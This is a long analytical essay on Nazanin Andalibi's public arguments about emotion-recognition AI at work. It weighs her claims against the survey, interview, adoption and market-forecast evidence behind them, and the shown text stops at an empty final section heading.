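# Nazanin Andalibi's Public Commentary on Emotion-Tracking AI

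## Emotion AI and Andalibi's public record on it

Nazanin Andalibi is an associate professor at the University of Michigan School of Information who studies emotion AI, software said to infer a person's feelings, mood or mental state from data such as the face, voice, text or signals from the body. It is also called emotion recognition or affective computing, the name of the research field Rosalind Picard founded in the 1990s. Andalibi publishes academic studies of how people view these systems, and since 2022 she has also made her case to general audiences in articles, interviews and a podcast. Much of that commentary concerns the workplace, where employers choose the software that analyzes their employees.

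### What the software takes in and puts out

The insurer MetLife has for years run software that listens to its call center agents, according to Tech Brew's *Workplace surveillance gets an emotional upgrade*. The software scores the energy, pace and tone of an agent's voice, and if the agent sounds tired, a picture of a coffee cup appears on the screen as a reminder to perk up. Most emotion AI works in roughly the same way. It measures a signal and uses the measurements to label what the person supposedly feels, and then a person or program acts on the label.

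In *Emotion-tracking AI on the job*, an article for The Conversation, Andalibi (2024) lists signals such as vocal tone, facial expressions, text, data from wearable devices and the way people use their computers. *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (2025), her essay first published in the computing magazine Interactions, gives anger, stress, distraction and excitement as examples of the labels. When the journalist Ellen Cushing tried MorphCast on herself during a meeting with her boss, it rated her mostly "amused," "determined" and "interested," and occasionally "impatient."

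Workers do not always know this is happening. *Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023) describes products that mine data a company already holds, such as messages, security logs and location records, for signs of mood or well-being. Some products show the results to supervisors and department heads. Others restrict them to a security team looking for employees who might harm the company.

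The terms "validity" and "emotional labor" come up constantly in Andalibi's arguments. Validity is whether a system measures what it claims to measure, in this case what a person feels. A program can be excellent at finding smiles and still not be a valid detector of happiness. Emotional labor is the effort of managing one's feelings, or the display of them, to meet an employer's expectations. A call center agent performs emotional labor when she brightens her voice for an angry customer, and having to do so for emotion-tracking software as well adds to that labor.

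### Whether a face or a voice reveals a feeling

Many emotion AI products are based on the work of the psychologist Paul Ekman, who held that people everywhere share six basic emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) and express them in recognizable ways. If he was right, the main difficulty in reading feelings from faces is technical.

Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, is the best-known critic of that view. Northeastern University's *Emotion AI separating facts from fiction* summarizes her account, in which the brain builds each emotion as the occasion requires rather than having it built in from birth. If so, anger has no fixed facial signature for a camera to find. Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (November 30, 2026) presents her position that machine learning has not settled the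 dispute, and that detecting a smile is different from detecting amusement. Among its examples is a program that in 2005 rated the Mona Lisa 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry, though a painting has no feelings to check those percentages against. India New England News' *Can AI Really Read Human Emotions?* (November 30, 2026) carried the same message.

Support for this position extends beyond one laboratory. The Association for Psychological Science commissioned Barrett and four other scientists from rival theoretical camps to review the evidence on facial expressions. They spent two years reviewing more than 1,000 studies and were surprised to find that they agreed. Barrett said of the result that companies "can detect a scowl, but that's not the same thing as detecting anger."

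One number from her has traveled widely: people in the United States scowl in only about 35% of the cases when they are angry. A detector that relied on scowls would therefore miss roughly two angry people in three. (The figure leaves open how many scowling people are angry, which is what an employer looking at a scowl would need to know. Some of them are just concentrating.)

The evidence here is thinner for the voice. Barrett told Cushing that tones, like facial movements, "don't have inherent emotional meaning" and take their meaning from the situation, but the big review dealt with faces. There is some evidence from actual offices, as Roemmich and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which leading automatic measures of emotion failed to match what workers reported feeling. A system may still do better than guessing in some settings, and a vendor could in principle show that it does, but the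 research undercuts the general assumption that an expression or a tone can stand in for a feeling.

### Andalibi's work and public commentary

Andalibi studies human-computer interaction, or how people use and experience technology, with a focus on social computing. She trained in theoretical computer science before earning a doctorate in information studies. The University of Michigan School of Information's profile *Nazanin Andalibi* lists a $649,124 CAREER award from the US National Science Foundation for a project on the ethical, privacy and justice implications of emotion AI in high-stakes settings. According to Digital Futures' *Nazanin Andalibi*, she has received $1.16 million in total from the foundation and has given invited remarks at the US Federal Trade Commission.

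Andalibi was scholar in residence at Digital Futures, a research center in Stockholm, from March through June 2026. While there, she worked mainly on a book about systems that claim to infer or predict human affect, a broad term for emotion and mood. The book examines the politics of these systems and other possible ways of bringing affect and technology together. She told her hosts she was still "in the mess" of writing it.

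The list below covers her public pieces and press appearances on emotion AI. If a date comes from her school's notice, the original may have come out slightly earlier.

- 2022: Protocol, a technology news site, quotes her.
- July 5, 2022: her school reports that Tech Monitor has quoted her on why companies invest in emotion recognition, in University of Michigan School of Information's *Andalibi* (2022).
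- March 2024: she publishes her article on workers' fears in The Conversation.
- March 29, 2024: Hindi (2024), in *Andalibi*, reports that Government Technology has quoted her in a piece on the European Union's AI Act.
- February 6, 2025: Hindi (2025), in *Andalibi*, announces her podcast interview, World Privacy Forum's *Emotion Recognition and What Nazanin Andalibi's Research Tells Us about Its Impacts*.
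- March 2025: she publishes her essay in Interactions.
- April 30, 2025: her school publicizes her survey on how comfortable Americans are with emotion AI, in University of Michigan School of Information's *Feeling unheard* (2025).
- Spring 2026: she discusses her work and the book in Digital Futures' *Exploring Emotion AI and Justice*.

Her university profile also says that CNN, TIME, Fast Company, The Atlantic and Huffington Post have featured her work, but it doesn't identify the articles. They may not be about emotion AI, since she has also done substantial research on pregnancy loss, abortion, endometriosis and social media. Coverage of her team does not always feature her, either. When Business Insider wrote about emotion AI at work in November 2023, it quoted her co-author Kat Roemmich (Hindi, 2023, in *Roemmich*).

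### The claim that over half of large employers use it

Andalibi wrote in The Conversation that "over 50%" of large US employers use emotion AI to infer their employees' internal states, and that the practice grew during the COVID-19 pandemic. This claim does not hold up as stated.

Her link for it goes to *The Future of Employee Monitoring*, an article by the research and advisory firm Gartner, which surveyed 239 large corporations in 2018 about what it called "nontraditional" monitoring. CFN's *Workplace tracking is growing fast. Most workers don't seem very concerned* reports that more than 50% used such monitoring, up from 30% in 2015, and lists the methods included: analyzing the text of emails and social media messages, looking at who meets with whom, combing through telephone transcripts, and collecting genetic data. SHRM's *Watching the Workers* cites Gartner's Brian Kropp for a slightly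 lower figure, 46% in 2018, and a projection of well over 50% for the following year. Kropp's examples include logging computer use and tracking employees' movements.

Some of that could involve emotion AI, since software that analyzes email may well score its emotional tone. But the survey measured a much larger category, and a company that only tracked who met with whom would have counted too. These accounts of the survey don't report emotion AI separately.

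A year before the article, Roemmich and colleagues cited another Gartner figure, a 2021 forecast that 50% of US employers would use emotion AI by 2024 to monitor their employees' mental well-being. Unlike the survey, this forecast is about emotion AI. The claim in The Conversation seems to combine the two, since "over 50%" and "large employers" match the survey, while the technology matches the forecast.

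The evidence for growth during the pandemic is stronger, but it too covers more than emotion AI. Turner (2022) reported in *The Right Way to Monitor Your Employee Productivity* that Gartner found the number of large employers using tools to track their workers had doubled since the pandemic began.

Newer figures make "over 50%" harder to believe, at least for 2024. IT Brew's *When monitoring employees be ready to answer why* (2026) describes a September 2025 Gartner survey in which 69% of respondents said their organization monitored them in some way, and 35% said it examined activity on work devices. A Financial Times column from August 2026, reprinted as The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026), cites Gartner's finding that nearly two-thirds of large US companies monitor employees "in some form." That total includes location tracking,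 keystroke logging and screenshots. If more than half of large companies used emotion AI, they would make up over three-quarters of those that monitor employees at all.

The fullest recent account of how emotion AI is actually used is Cushing's May 2026 report in The Atlantic, *The Rise of Emotional Surveillance*, which covers particular companies and products. The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows* lists them. Besides MetLife, they include Burger King, which is piloting a headset chatbot named Patty that rates how friendly employees sound. The furniture maker Framery has tested office chairs with sensors for heart rate, breathing and nervousness. The add-on Aware analyzes sentiment in the workplace chat program Slack, and the startup Imentiv sells emotional analysis of job candidates.

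This is good evidence that emotion AI has reached call centers, restaurants, offices and hiring, but it isn't enough to estimate how widely it is used. Two of the examples are a pilot and a test, and a product on sale may have few buyers. Not every harm in the report comes from emotion AI, either. Social workers at UnitedHealth got lower ratings because their keyboards were idle while they talked to patients, which is a failure of ordinary productivity tracking. Patents are weaker evidence. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have all applied for patents on ways of recording expressions or inferring emotion, but most patents never become products, as the column in The Irish Times notes.

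In fairness to Andalibi, nobody seems to have a good count of the employers using emotion AI, and it would be hard to get one. Employers can run emotion AI on data they already collect, and only a handful of US states require them to disclose electronic monitoring. Surveys of workers will miss uses that workers haven't noticed, so the true share could be higher than the named examples suggest. "Over 50%" is still not a finding about emotion AI, and anyone repeating it should say what Gartner counted.

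### The $446.6 billion market

The other figure is from the Interactions essay, where Andalibi writes that the market for emotion AI "is expected to grow to $446.6 billion by 2032." She accurately reproduces the figure from a press release by the market research firm Global Market Insights.

Global Market Insights' *Affective Computing Market Size & Share 2024* (2024) covers hardware, software and services, a market worth $62 billion in 2023 and growing by about 25% a year. Software made up a little over 45% of the 2023 total. The report's list of leading companies includes the chipmakers Intel, Qualcomm and Xilinx. One of its examples of new products is an image sensor that detects whether a person is present and unlocks a device by face, which is very different from software that judges whether an employee is stressed. The report lists customers in health care, cars, consumer electronics,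 retail, education, gaming and advertising, plus "others," but has no category for employers or human resources.

Andalibi does not present the $446.6 billion as spending by employers, and she makes the growth of workplace use a separate point. But because the essay is about the workplace, a reader could easily think the figure refers to the workplace too.

Other forecasts are very different. Stratistics MRC's *Emotion AI Market Forecasts to 2032*, which treats emotion AI and affective computing as the same thing, forecasts $13.7 billion for the same year, about 3% of the figure Andalibi used. *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, a 2023 paper Andalibi co-authored with Corvite, Roemmich and others, cites $43.3 billion by 2027. Georgia Tech (2025) and The Atlantic give lower figures still. 360iResearch's own forecast for 2032 fell from $771.64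 billion in *Affective Computing Market by Application* to $291.64 billion in the next edition, *Affective Computing Market by Application, Technology, Component, Deployment Mode*.

| Source | Market | Starting value | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Affective Computing Market by Application* | Affective computing | $75.84 billion (2024) | $771.64 billion (2032) |
| Global Market Insights | Affective computing | $62 billion (2023) | $446.6 billion (2032) |
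| 360iResearch | Affective computing | $88.30 billion (2025) | $291.64 billion (2032) |
| Corvite and colleagues | Emotion AI | $23 billion (2022) | $43.3 billion (2027) |
| Stratistics MRC | Emotion AI | $3.31 billion (2025) | $13.7 billion (2032) |
| The Atlantic | Emotion AI | About a third of the forecast | $9 billion (2030) |
| Georgia Tech | Emotion AI | $3.7 billion (2024) | $7 billion (2029) |

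The forecasts cover different years, but that explains little of the spread, because their starting values are already far apart. Most of it probably comes from what each firm chose to include. All the forecasts predict growth, though they come from firms that sell reports on growing markets. None gives a separate figure for what employers spend on reading their workers' feelings.

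## Would accurate emotion AI still harm workers?

Andalibi closes her article in The Conversation by arguing that emotion AI would harm the workers it analyzes even if it read every feeling correctly. Barrett's criticism, by contrast, is about validity, and a vendor could in principle answer it by building a better product.

### The argument step by step

The argument runs as follows:

1. Either an emotion AI system measures what it claims to measure, without bias, or it doesn't.
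2. If it does, workers lose privacy over their feelings and take on extra emotional labor to manage what they display.
3. If it doesn't, employers judge workers by wrong readings that they believe to be right, and workers still have to put effort into looking right to the software.
4. Either way, emotion AI harms workers.

The conclusion follows if steps 2 and 3 are true. Most real systems will read some people well and others badly, but that doesn't help a vendor's case, because such a system would cause some of both kinds of harm.

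The argument depends mostly on step 2, which separates Andalibi's position from the complaint that the technology doesn't work. Half of that step is almost true by definition. A manager who learns from an accurate system that an employee is anxious has learned something the employee might have kept private. The same applies to good feelings. A teacher whom Roemmich and colleagues interviewed imagined a system that showed her employer she was happy, and said, "I don't know that anybody needs to know that either."

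The other half, emotional labor, depends on how workers respond. Andalibi's evidence for how they respond comes from two studies her group published in 2023, a survey and a set of interviews.

### What the survey percentages mean

Corvite and colleagues analyzed written answers from 395 US adults recruited through the online survey platform Prolific. Of these, 289 came from a sample that matched the US population by age, sex and race or ethnicity. The other 106 were extra participants from groups that the researchers thought emotion AI was more likely to harm: people of color, trans and nonbinary people, and people with current or past mental illness.

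Participants read 28 short scenarios in which their employer used a computer program to detect their emotional state, either from what they said and wrote or from images of their face. The scenarios covered 14 purposes, such as finding employees who needed mental health support, diagnosing dementia early and assessing job performance. After rating how comfortable each scenario made them, participants described in their own words the benefits and the risks or concerns they saw. The researchers sorted these answers into themes.

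Andalibi reports four of the results in The Conversation:

- 32% saw no benefit to themselves.
- 51% raised privacy.
- 36% worried about wrong inferences that employers would take at face value.
- 33% worried about unjust employment decisions, such as firing someone or denying a promotion.

The privacy figure relates to step 2, and the figure for wrong inferences relates to step 3. Either problem could lead to unjust decisions, because an employer can fire someone over a correct reading as well as a wrong one. One participant, a Black woman with several mental health conditions, feared discrimination if her employer found out about them, and an accurate system would reveal them.

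All four percentages describe the full group of 395, and it is easy to read too much into them. Take the 51%, which is about 201 people. Because the oversample makes up 27% of the group, the figure isn't an estimate for US adults, and Corvite and colleagues don't claim that their findings represent workers as a whole. One might suspect that the oversample pushed the number up. It may have done the opposite. Only 36.7% of the people who raised privacy belonged to a marginalized group, compared with 73% to 86% for the other common concerns. (The gap is so wide that one might also suspect a misprint.)

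The scenarios were hypothetical, so the 51% expected a loss of privacy when they imagined emotion AI at work. The researchers didn't require participants to have encountered it or to have a job. A hundred participants were outside the paid workforce, such as retirees, full-time students and caregivers, and 47 were looking for work.

The 51% also counts only people who brought up privacy themselves. The researchers asked for concerns but gave no list to choose from, and the scenarios didn't suggest any harms. If they had asked everyone directly whether emotion AI threatened their privacy, more people would probably have said yes. The figure doesn't show that the other 49% were unconcerned or that everyone in the 51% cared a great deal.

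The 32% needs to be interpreted differently, because the 28 scenarios participants read had already suggested many benefits. About a third of participants remained unpersuaded, and some of the rest may simply have repeated a benefit they had just read about.

Emotional labor appears in both branches of the argument, but it has much thinner support in the survey. Andalibi writes in The Conversation that participants "would either refuse to work at a place that uses emotion AI" or behave so that the software read them favorably. She gives no percentages, so a reader could easily think that most participants had said one or the other. In the paper, 7.6% of participants (about 30 people) expected to change how they acted or felt, and 3.5% expected to refuse emotion AI, for instance by quitting. These are probably undercounts, since the researchers asked about benefits and concerns, not about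 what people would do.

### What workers told the interviewers

The better evidence on emotional labor comes from Roemmich and colleagues, who interviewed 15 US workers for about 90 minutes each between June and October 2021. Six of them knew that their employer used emotion AI. The other nine didn't know whether theirs did, so the researchers asked them to imagine it added to the monitoring they already had. A worker with security cameras, for example, would imagine that the cameras could also detect emotions.

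For the workers who had experienced it, emotion AI enforced the cheerfulness their jobs already demanded. A customer service representative said that when the software judged her not perky enough, it messaged her, "Hey, we need you to smile more, you got this!" She had to stay upbeat even with customers who insulted her or refused her help because she was Black. She said the monitoring "drains the snot out of" her.

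Workers also used emotional labor to protect their privacy. One teacher's employer analyzed her face and voice during remote lessons and counted the results toward her performance metrics. She disagreed with an automated lesson plan and didn't want her employer to know, so she worked to control her expression and lower her voice. Her employer coached teachers on how to feel about the lesson plans and warned them that they "might not get rehired." Before emotion AI, a polite face would have been enough to hide her opinion, but now she had to work harder to hide it and could be less sure of succeeding.

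The most serious case in the interviews seems to involve a correct reading of a worker's emotions. A health care aide described a pregnant colleague whose employer used emotion AI to monitor how staff treated patients. When the employer raised concerns about her negative emotions, the colleague felt forced to reveal her pregnancy to explain them. The employer told her to improve or quit, and she eventually left. The account is secondhand and lacks the employer's side, but it shows how step 2 could do real damage even when the software is right about how a worker feels.

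### Masking, and what accuracy would change

In The Conversation, Andalibi illustrates emotional labor mainly with a survey participant who expected to "exert a massive amount of energy masking even when alone in my office," and to be distracted and unproductive as a result. The paper gives the full answer, in which the participant, who is disabled and has multiple health conditions, explains masking as "engaging in neurotypical/expected behaviors when they aren't natural to me." The participant expected the software to flag them constantly if the masking failed.

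Suppose this person is concentrating happily, with a blank face and no eye contact. A system that expects happy people to smile would label them unhappy or disengaged, so they spend the day making themselves smile. Colleagues can prompt the same effort, but closing an office door gives some relief from them. It doesn't help with software that monitors the person through a webcam.

This is a good example of step 3 but not a very good example of step 2, because a truly accurate system would recognize that the blank face belonged to a contented person, removing one reason for masking. A better example of step 2 is a full-time employee who wrote that she "would fake a smile or otherwise try to fool the software" to keep her employer from knowing her mental state, because she would have more to hide from an accurate system.

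Faking a smile works only against software that relies on outward signs, and such software isn't accurate about people who fake them. If a system really did detect feelings, masking would be pointless, and a worker could get an acceptable reading only by changing the feeling itself. Two of the workers interviewed by Roemmich and colleagues described something close to this. The teacher felt that she wasn't even allowed to have negative emotions at work, however well she concealed them, and the health care aide found a similar pressure "overwhelming." So emotional labor may well persist, in a more intrusive form, even if the systems were perfectly accurate. But the evidence for that is two people who feared the software could see through them, and nobody has shown that the systems monitoring them were accurate.

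Roemmich and colleagues accept that better accuracy would reduce some harms, such as damage to a worker's reputation, but make others worse. The table below applies that idea to cases from the two studies.

| Harm | Likely effect of better accuracy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Shrinks | A factory team lead whose face people misread as stoic or upset when she is happy |
| Effort to avoid a wrong label | Shrinks, if workers trust the system | The participant who expected to mask alone in the office |
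| Loss of privacy | Grows | The teacher who disagreed with the lesson plan |
| Effort to hide a feeling | Grows, until hiding no longer works | The employee who would fake a smile |
| Stress of constant monitoring | Probably changes little | A call center worker who felt "a sense of...worrying" throughout |

"Either way" therefore doesn't mean that accuracy makes no difference to workers. The team lead would gain from it and the teacher would lose.

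### Expected harm and observed harm

Most of this evidence concerns what people think would happen. Corvite and colleagues reply that they set out to study attitudes, for which scenarios work well, and they cite research suggesting that people tend to act much as they predict in such scenarios. That is a reasonable defense of a prediction like "I would fake a smile," but a weaker defense of a prediction that an employer would fire people over their scores, because the participant is guessing at someone else's behavior.

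A stronger reply is that six of the interviewees had experienced emotion AI at work. Roemmich and colleagues found similar themes among these six and the nine who responded to scenarios, which is some reason to trust the scenarios. But six is a small number, and most had public-facing jobs that already required a lot of emotional labor. The study doesn't compare them with colleagues who worked without emotion AI, or with themselves before it arrived. It also relies on the workers' own understanding of what their employers' tools inferred. The study gives good reason to believe that emotion AI has harmed some workers, but it doesn't show how many.

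Research from outside Andalibi's group offers limited evidence. *It's Always a Losing Game* (Sum, Shi and Fox, 2024) examines workplace surveillance through 200 Reddit posts, with their comments, and 10 interviews with employees and managers. Workers described significant stress, lower productivity and a greater risk of discipline. The paper also cites a study of London bus drivers who changed their behavior to keep monitoring systems from flagging them, which resembles masking. However, it covers surveillance of every kind, from cameras to activity tracking, so its results can't isolate what emotion AI adds. People with complaints are also more likely to post, and 70 of the 200 posts came from r/antiwork, a forum with a clear political leaning.

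Step 3 also has a weak point, the assumption that employers will believe wrong readings. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, interviewed 13 representatives at a power grid company's call center, where an AI assistant labeled customers' emotions. One representative complained that the assistant went by volume alone and often mistook a normal speaking voice for a bad attitude. Most of the 13 ignored the labels, saying they could easily tell how a customer felt.

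This is only partly encouraging. The representatives could hear the customer, and they had no reason to punish anyone over a label. A manager who looks at a month of scores hasn't heard the calls. In the interviews by Roemmich and colleagues, the call center worker described a colleague whose performance review drew partly on emotion tracking from video. The tracking suggested that the colleague was dissatisfied, and managers began to doubt whether the colleague was "up to the role." Wrong readings are dangerous when the person acting on them can't easily check them, as is often the case for managers using workplace dashboards.

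Andalibi's university presented harms she expected as harm already under way among employees in general. In March 2024, Government Technology quoted her in an article on the European Union's AI Act, which restricts emotion recognition at work. In TRAILS's reprint of the article, *What Will the EU AI Act Mean for Ed Tech*, she says that the harms to workers "would include harms to qualities like privacy and well-being," as well as to their performance and employment status. The University of Michigan School of Information put her name before the headline of its notice, "The use of emotion-recognition technologies in the workplace is harming employees," which attributes that claim to her.

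Andalibi's own wording varies, so the university doesn't deserve all the blame. In *Emotion AI in the Future of Work*, the abstract of a January talk, Andalibi (2024) writes that emotion AI "can contribute to marginalization and harm." In the abstract of a University of Michigan talk with the same title, she is similarly careful, writing that many harms "would persist" after technical reforms. Yet in The Conversation, published the same month as the quote, she comes close to the headline by referring to "harms experienced by workers," even though the survey she had just described asked people to imagine their workplaces.

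### Workers who don't know about it

Workers who never find out about emotion AI don't mask their emotions for it, so they avoid both the extra emotional labor and the stress of feeling watched. Much of steps 2 and 3 therefore doesn't apply to them.

The remaining harms are still serious. A worker can lose privacy without noticing, and can lose a promotion because of a bad score without learning that the score existed. Secrecy makes step 3 worse in one respect, because workers can't correct a reading they don't know about.

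Andalibi's studies also suggest that workers may mask their emotions without being sure they are being monitored. In The Conversation, she calls emotion AI "panopticon-like", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching and so had to behave as if one always were. Roemmich and colleagues similarly argue that workers' perceptions of emotion AI have harmful consequences whatever the technology's current limitations. If so, an employer could cause masking by announcing a system, even if it never switched the system on. This puts a considerate employer in an awkward position, because telling workers about the software is fair but could also lead them to mask their emotions.

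### Harm on both branches, and benefits

Even if emotion AI harms workers both when it is accurate and when it is inaccurate, the argument doesn't establish that the harm outweighs the benefit. The same argument applies to drug tests for train drivers, since an accurate test intrudes on the driver's privacy and an inaccurate one can get an innocent driver fired. Many people would accept the tests anyway because they might prevent crashes.

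Some participants saw benefits in emotion AI. One, a factory team lead, thought it could prevent accidents by detecting fatigue around dangerous machinery, though she said an inaccurate reading of her own face was "probably [her] biggest fear." In the survey by Corvite and colleagues, 30.6% of participants mentioned more support for, or awareness of, their health needs as a possible benefit. One hoped a system might notice a relapse of obsessive-compulsive disorder before they did.

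The best reply in Andalibi's papers is that employers control whether workers benefit. Participants who hoped for support often added a condition, such as "if employers are fair and understanding," but workers lose privacy as soon as the employer has the data. Some benefits to employers also directly harm workers. An audit manager told Roemmich and colleagues that emotion AI could provide "concrete data" to "build a case" against an employee the company wanted to fire. Workers also cannot easily refuse tracking that harms them more than it helps. The call center worker's employer asked for consent to camera tracking, but anyone who wanted to keep their job had to sign.

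This is a good reason not to take promised benefits at face value, but it applies to some designs more than others. Roemmich and colleagues describe a version of Microsoft's Viva platform that shows individual well-being data only to the employee and gives managers combined figures with added privacy protections. A fatigue alarm could similarly warn only the machine operator. Step 2 is much weaker for such systems because the employer never sees the individual reading. Roemmich and colleagues answer that these techniques offer limited privacy guarantees, and that only declining to adopt emotion AI would prevent all the harms they identify.

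Corvite and colleagues don't go as far as that recommendation, but they end their discussion by asking whether employers can defend using emotion AI at all. That question fits the evidence better than a blanket refusal, because neither study measured the size of the benefits. Employers might be able to defend a fatigue alarm that only the operator sees. A mood score in a performance review would have to benefit workers substantially to make up for the harm it does them, and nothing in either study suggests that it does.

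## Does emotion AI worsen the problems it is sold to solve?

Companies sell emotion AI as a way to improve workers' well-being, raise their performance and make hiring fair. In her Interactions essay of March 2025, Andalibi argues that the people it analyzes report or expect damage to those same things. One of her examples is CallFinder, which analyzes the emotions of customers and agents during phone calls and promises both of them a better experience. The essay matches promises with complaints as follows:

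| Promise | What people report or expect |
|---|---|
| Better performance | Anxiety, and distraction from trying to get a favorable reading |
| Better well-being | The strain of changing what they feel and what they show |
| Fair hiring | Wrong or discriminatory readings, lost privacy and psychological harm |

The first two complaints come from the 2023 survey, whose participants were imagining emotion AI at their workplace. The third comes from interviews with job seekers.

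Andalibi makes a weaker and a stronger version of this claim. In the body of the essay, she writes that much of what people find harmful is what proponents say the technology will improve. Her evidence supports that, because it only requires the promises and the complaints to be about the same things. The summary box at the top makes the stronger claim that emotion AI "often exacerbates the very problems its advocates claim it solves." To know how often, researchers would have to compare well-being, performance or fairness in workplaces with and without the software. None of the studies she cites for these promises made that comparison.

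She makes a similar argument about health care. Sellers say emotion AI will remove bias from diagnosis and help patients communicate with clinicians, but she sees a risk that patients will have less influence over their own care.

### Two claims in one word

Andalibi calls the sellers' approach techno-solutionist, meaning it treats a social problem as one that a technical product can fix. Her criticism combines two independent claims: that the product makes the problem worse, and that it does not address the problem's structural cause.

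Suppose a call center has too few agents, and they are stressed because the queue never gets shorter. The manager buys software that detects stress in an agent's voice and suggests a break. If agents become anxious about sounding stressed, the product has backfired. If they enjoy the breaks and feel a little better, it hasn't made their stress worse, but the center still has too few agents.

Andalibi writes that "deeper, structural problems" lie at the root of workers' diminished well-being. She doesn't say which problems she means or cite a study of them. The claim is still plausible, since few people would deny that pay, hours and staffing affect how workers feel. But a product can be useful without fixing the cause of a problem, as painkillers are. The objection that emotion AI leaves the cause in place is much more serious if employers buy the software instead of hiring more agents.

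The software could also have the opposite effect. If it showed that stress in one team had doubled after a round of layoffs, managers would find the cause harder to ignore. The outcome depends on what employers do with the readings, and the essay offers no evidence about that.

### What sellers and inventors promise

*Values in Emotion Artificial Intelligence Hiring Services* (Roemmich, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) examines what vendors tell employers. The vendors were hard to find. Andalibi and her co-authors first searched the company directory Crunchbase for terms such as "emotion recognition," but the search missed companies they already knew about. Retorio, which analyzes video interviews, described its product as "behavioral analytics AI" that revealed "soft skills."

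So they gathered a list of 3,195 vendors of human resources software from Crunchbase and three software review sites, and went through the websites by hand between May and July 2021. They kept the 229 that marketed their products for hiring decisions and claimed to infer candidates' emotions or related states. They then coded the claims line by line and grouped them into three promises:

- **Accuracy:** objective, unbiased decisions in place of human guesswork. Zappyhire said it would improve an employer's hiring accuracy by 72%.
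- **Fit:** candidates who share the company's values and will stay. HRPuls promised higher productivity, satisfaction and loyalty.
- **Authenticity:** the truth about who a candidate is. Ducknowl offered to "find the genuine candidate."

In the essay, Andalibi describes all 229 companies as emotion AI vendors, but in the paper, the researchers couldn't be certain that every company used emotion AI. They had only vague marketing copy to go on, and many of the products they quote were marketed as measuring personality or "culture fit" rather than feelings. HireVue, a well-known interview platform, is an example of a company that is hard to classify. The technology news site Tech Monitor reported in 2022 that HireVue had suspended its use of emotion recognition to assess candidates. Roemmich, Rosenberg and colleagues found that it had dropped facial analysis after heavy criticism, but that its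 website in 2021 still described inferring candidates' internal states from speech and text.

The websites show how vendors want employers to use their products, but the researchers warn against taking the sites as evidence of what happens in practice. The paper also presents the promises through quoted examples, without reporting how common each one is.

Even so, the software may not deliver two of the promised benefits, objective scoring and a good fit between candidate and employer. Vendors call their scoring objective because every candidate faces the same criteria, but Eightfold also offered to configure its product to each customer's requirements. If an employer's preferences are biased, the software applies the bias to every candidate, which the researchers call "subjective hiring at scale." As for fit, an ordinary interview lets both sides find out whether they suit each other, but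 a candidate who records answers for software learns very little about the employer. Unless they talk with a person later, they may take a job that suits them badly.

The patent evidence concerns inventors' plans. Boyd and Andalibi (2023), in *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace*, analyzed 86 patent applications. They recorded each system's planned input data, training method and outputs, and the actions it would take or prompt. They used these details to examine the ethical consequences of such systems and found, among other things, that the designs would collect data very broadly. The paper opens with a patent whose text suggests that employers use its output for "laying-off underperforming employees" and for promoting those with a positive attitude toward customers.

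These patent applications show what inventors intend, but they may never lead to products. The same is true of a recent Meta patent, mentioned in The Irish Times, for a wearable device that analyzes its wearer's emotions from their voice and surroundings.

The layoff patent still matters to the argument because workers in the survey feared that employers would fire people over their emotion readings, and at least one inventor had proposed something close to that as a selling point.

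The idea that emotion AI backfires is also complicated by the fact that the customer is the employer. Software that picks out employees with a poor attitude for dismissal may do exactly what the employer bought it to do. The employees are worse off because their interests conflict with the employer's. Andalibi's claim is strongest for promises to benefit workers, such as well-being, or everyone, such as fairness. Testing it for productivity and profit would require evidence about employers' results. In their interview study of workers, Roemmich and colleagues note that science has not firmly established that emotion AI improves those results, which is a good reason to distrust the sales pitch but isn't evidence that results get worse.

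### Fair hiring as an example

Pyle, Roemmich and Andalibi (2024) interviewed 14 US job seekers who had experienced interviews that used emotion AI. These included asynchronous video interviews, in which candidates record their answers without an interviewer present. An invented candidate can illustrate the job seekers' concerns, as Andalibi summarizes them in the essay.

Suppose a woman records her answers for a job application with a straight face, because that is how she looks when she concentrates. The system is built to expect more smiling from women than from men, so it gives her a lower score and doesn't recommend her. The job seekers worried about this kind of built-in expectation, and more generally about unfair decisions based on wrong or discriminatory readings. They also worried about privacy. A company holding a reading that she lacks enthusiasm could sell, share or leak it.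 If she has heard about such systems, she may force herself to smile throughout. Many of the job seekers' psychological concerns were about having to display emotions in ways that felt unnatural but might score well.

Her forced smile is also a problem for the vendor, because a product sold as a way to find genuine candidates has given her a reason to put on an act. University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?* describes research in which job seekers often overcompensated for nervousness in one-way interviews when they knew that AI would evaluate them, and the AI couldn't tell when they exaggerated. The research concerns AI evaluation in general, but it is close to a direct observation of the backfire that Andalibi describes.

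Fairness is harder to judge because human interviewers also favor candidates who smile. Roemmich, Rosenberg and colleagues cite research showing that interviewers prefer candidates who excite them, and that anxious or introverted candidates often do badly. A biased system makes hiring less fair only if it is worse than the people it replaces, or if many employers use the same system and it rejects the same candidates everywhere. Fourteen research interviews can reveal kinds of harm that researchers hadn't thought of, but they can't establish whether a system is less fair than human interviewers.

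Two much larger studies found advantages for AI. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 3,000 job applicants to different interview formats and compared how professional recruiters and AI assessed them. The recruiters showed several cognitive biases that the AI did not. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that, among 70,000 applicants, those interviewed by an AI voice agent were more likely to get an offer and to stay in the job.

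Neither study tested emotion AI itself, so a vendor can't use them to show that reading candidates' feelings improves hiring. But they do make it difficult to argue that hiring gets worse whenever software replaces a human interviewer, so a critic of emotion AI needs to show that the emotional readings themselves cause harm.

Andalibi was surprised that the job seekers appreciated only the convenience of doing these interviews remotely and in their own time. She points out that this doesn't require AI, since a recruiter can watch the recordings later. An employer might reply that nobody has time to watch a thousand recordings, and that without automatic scoring fewer applicants would get an interview. But software can assess what a candidate said without judging how she felt while saying it, so even if large employers need AI to offer this convenience, they don't need emotion AI.

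### Who decides what a person feels

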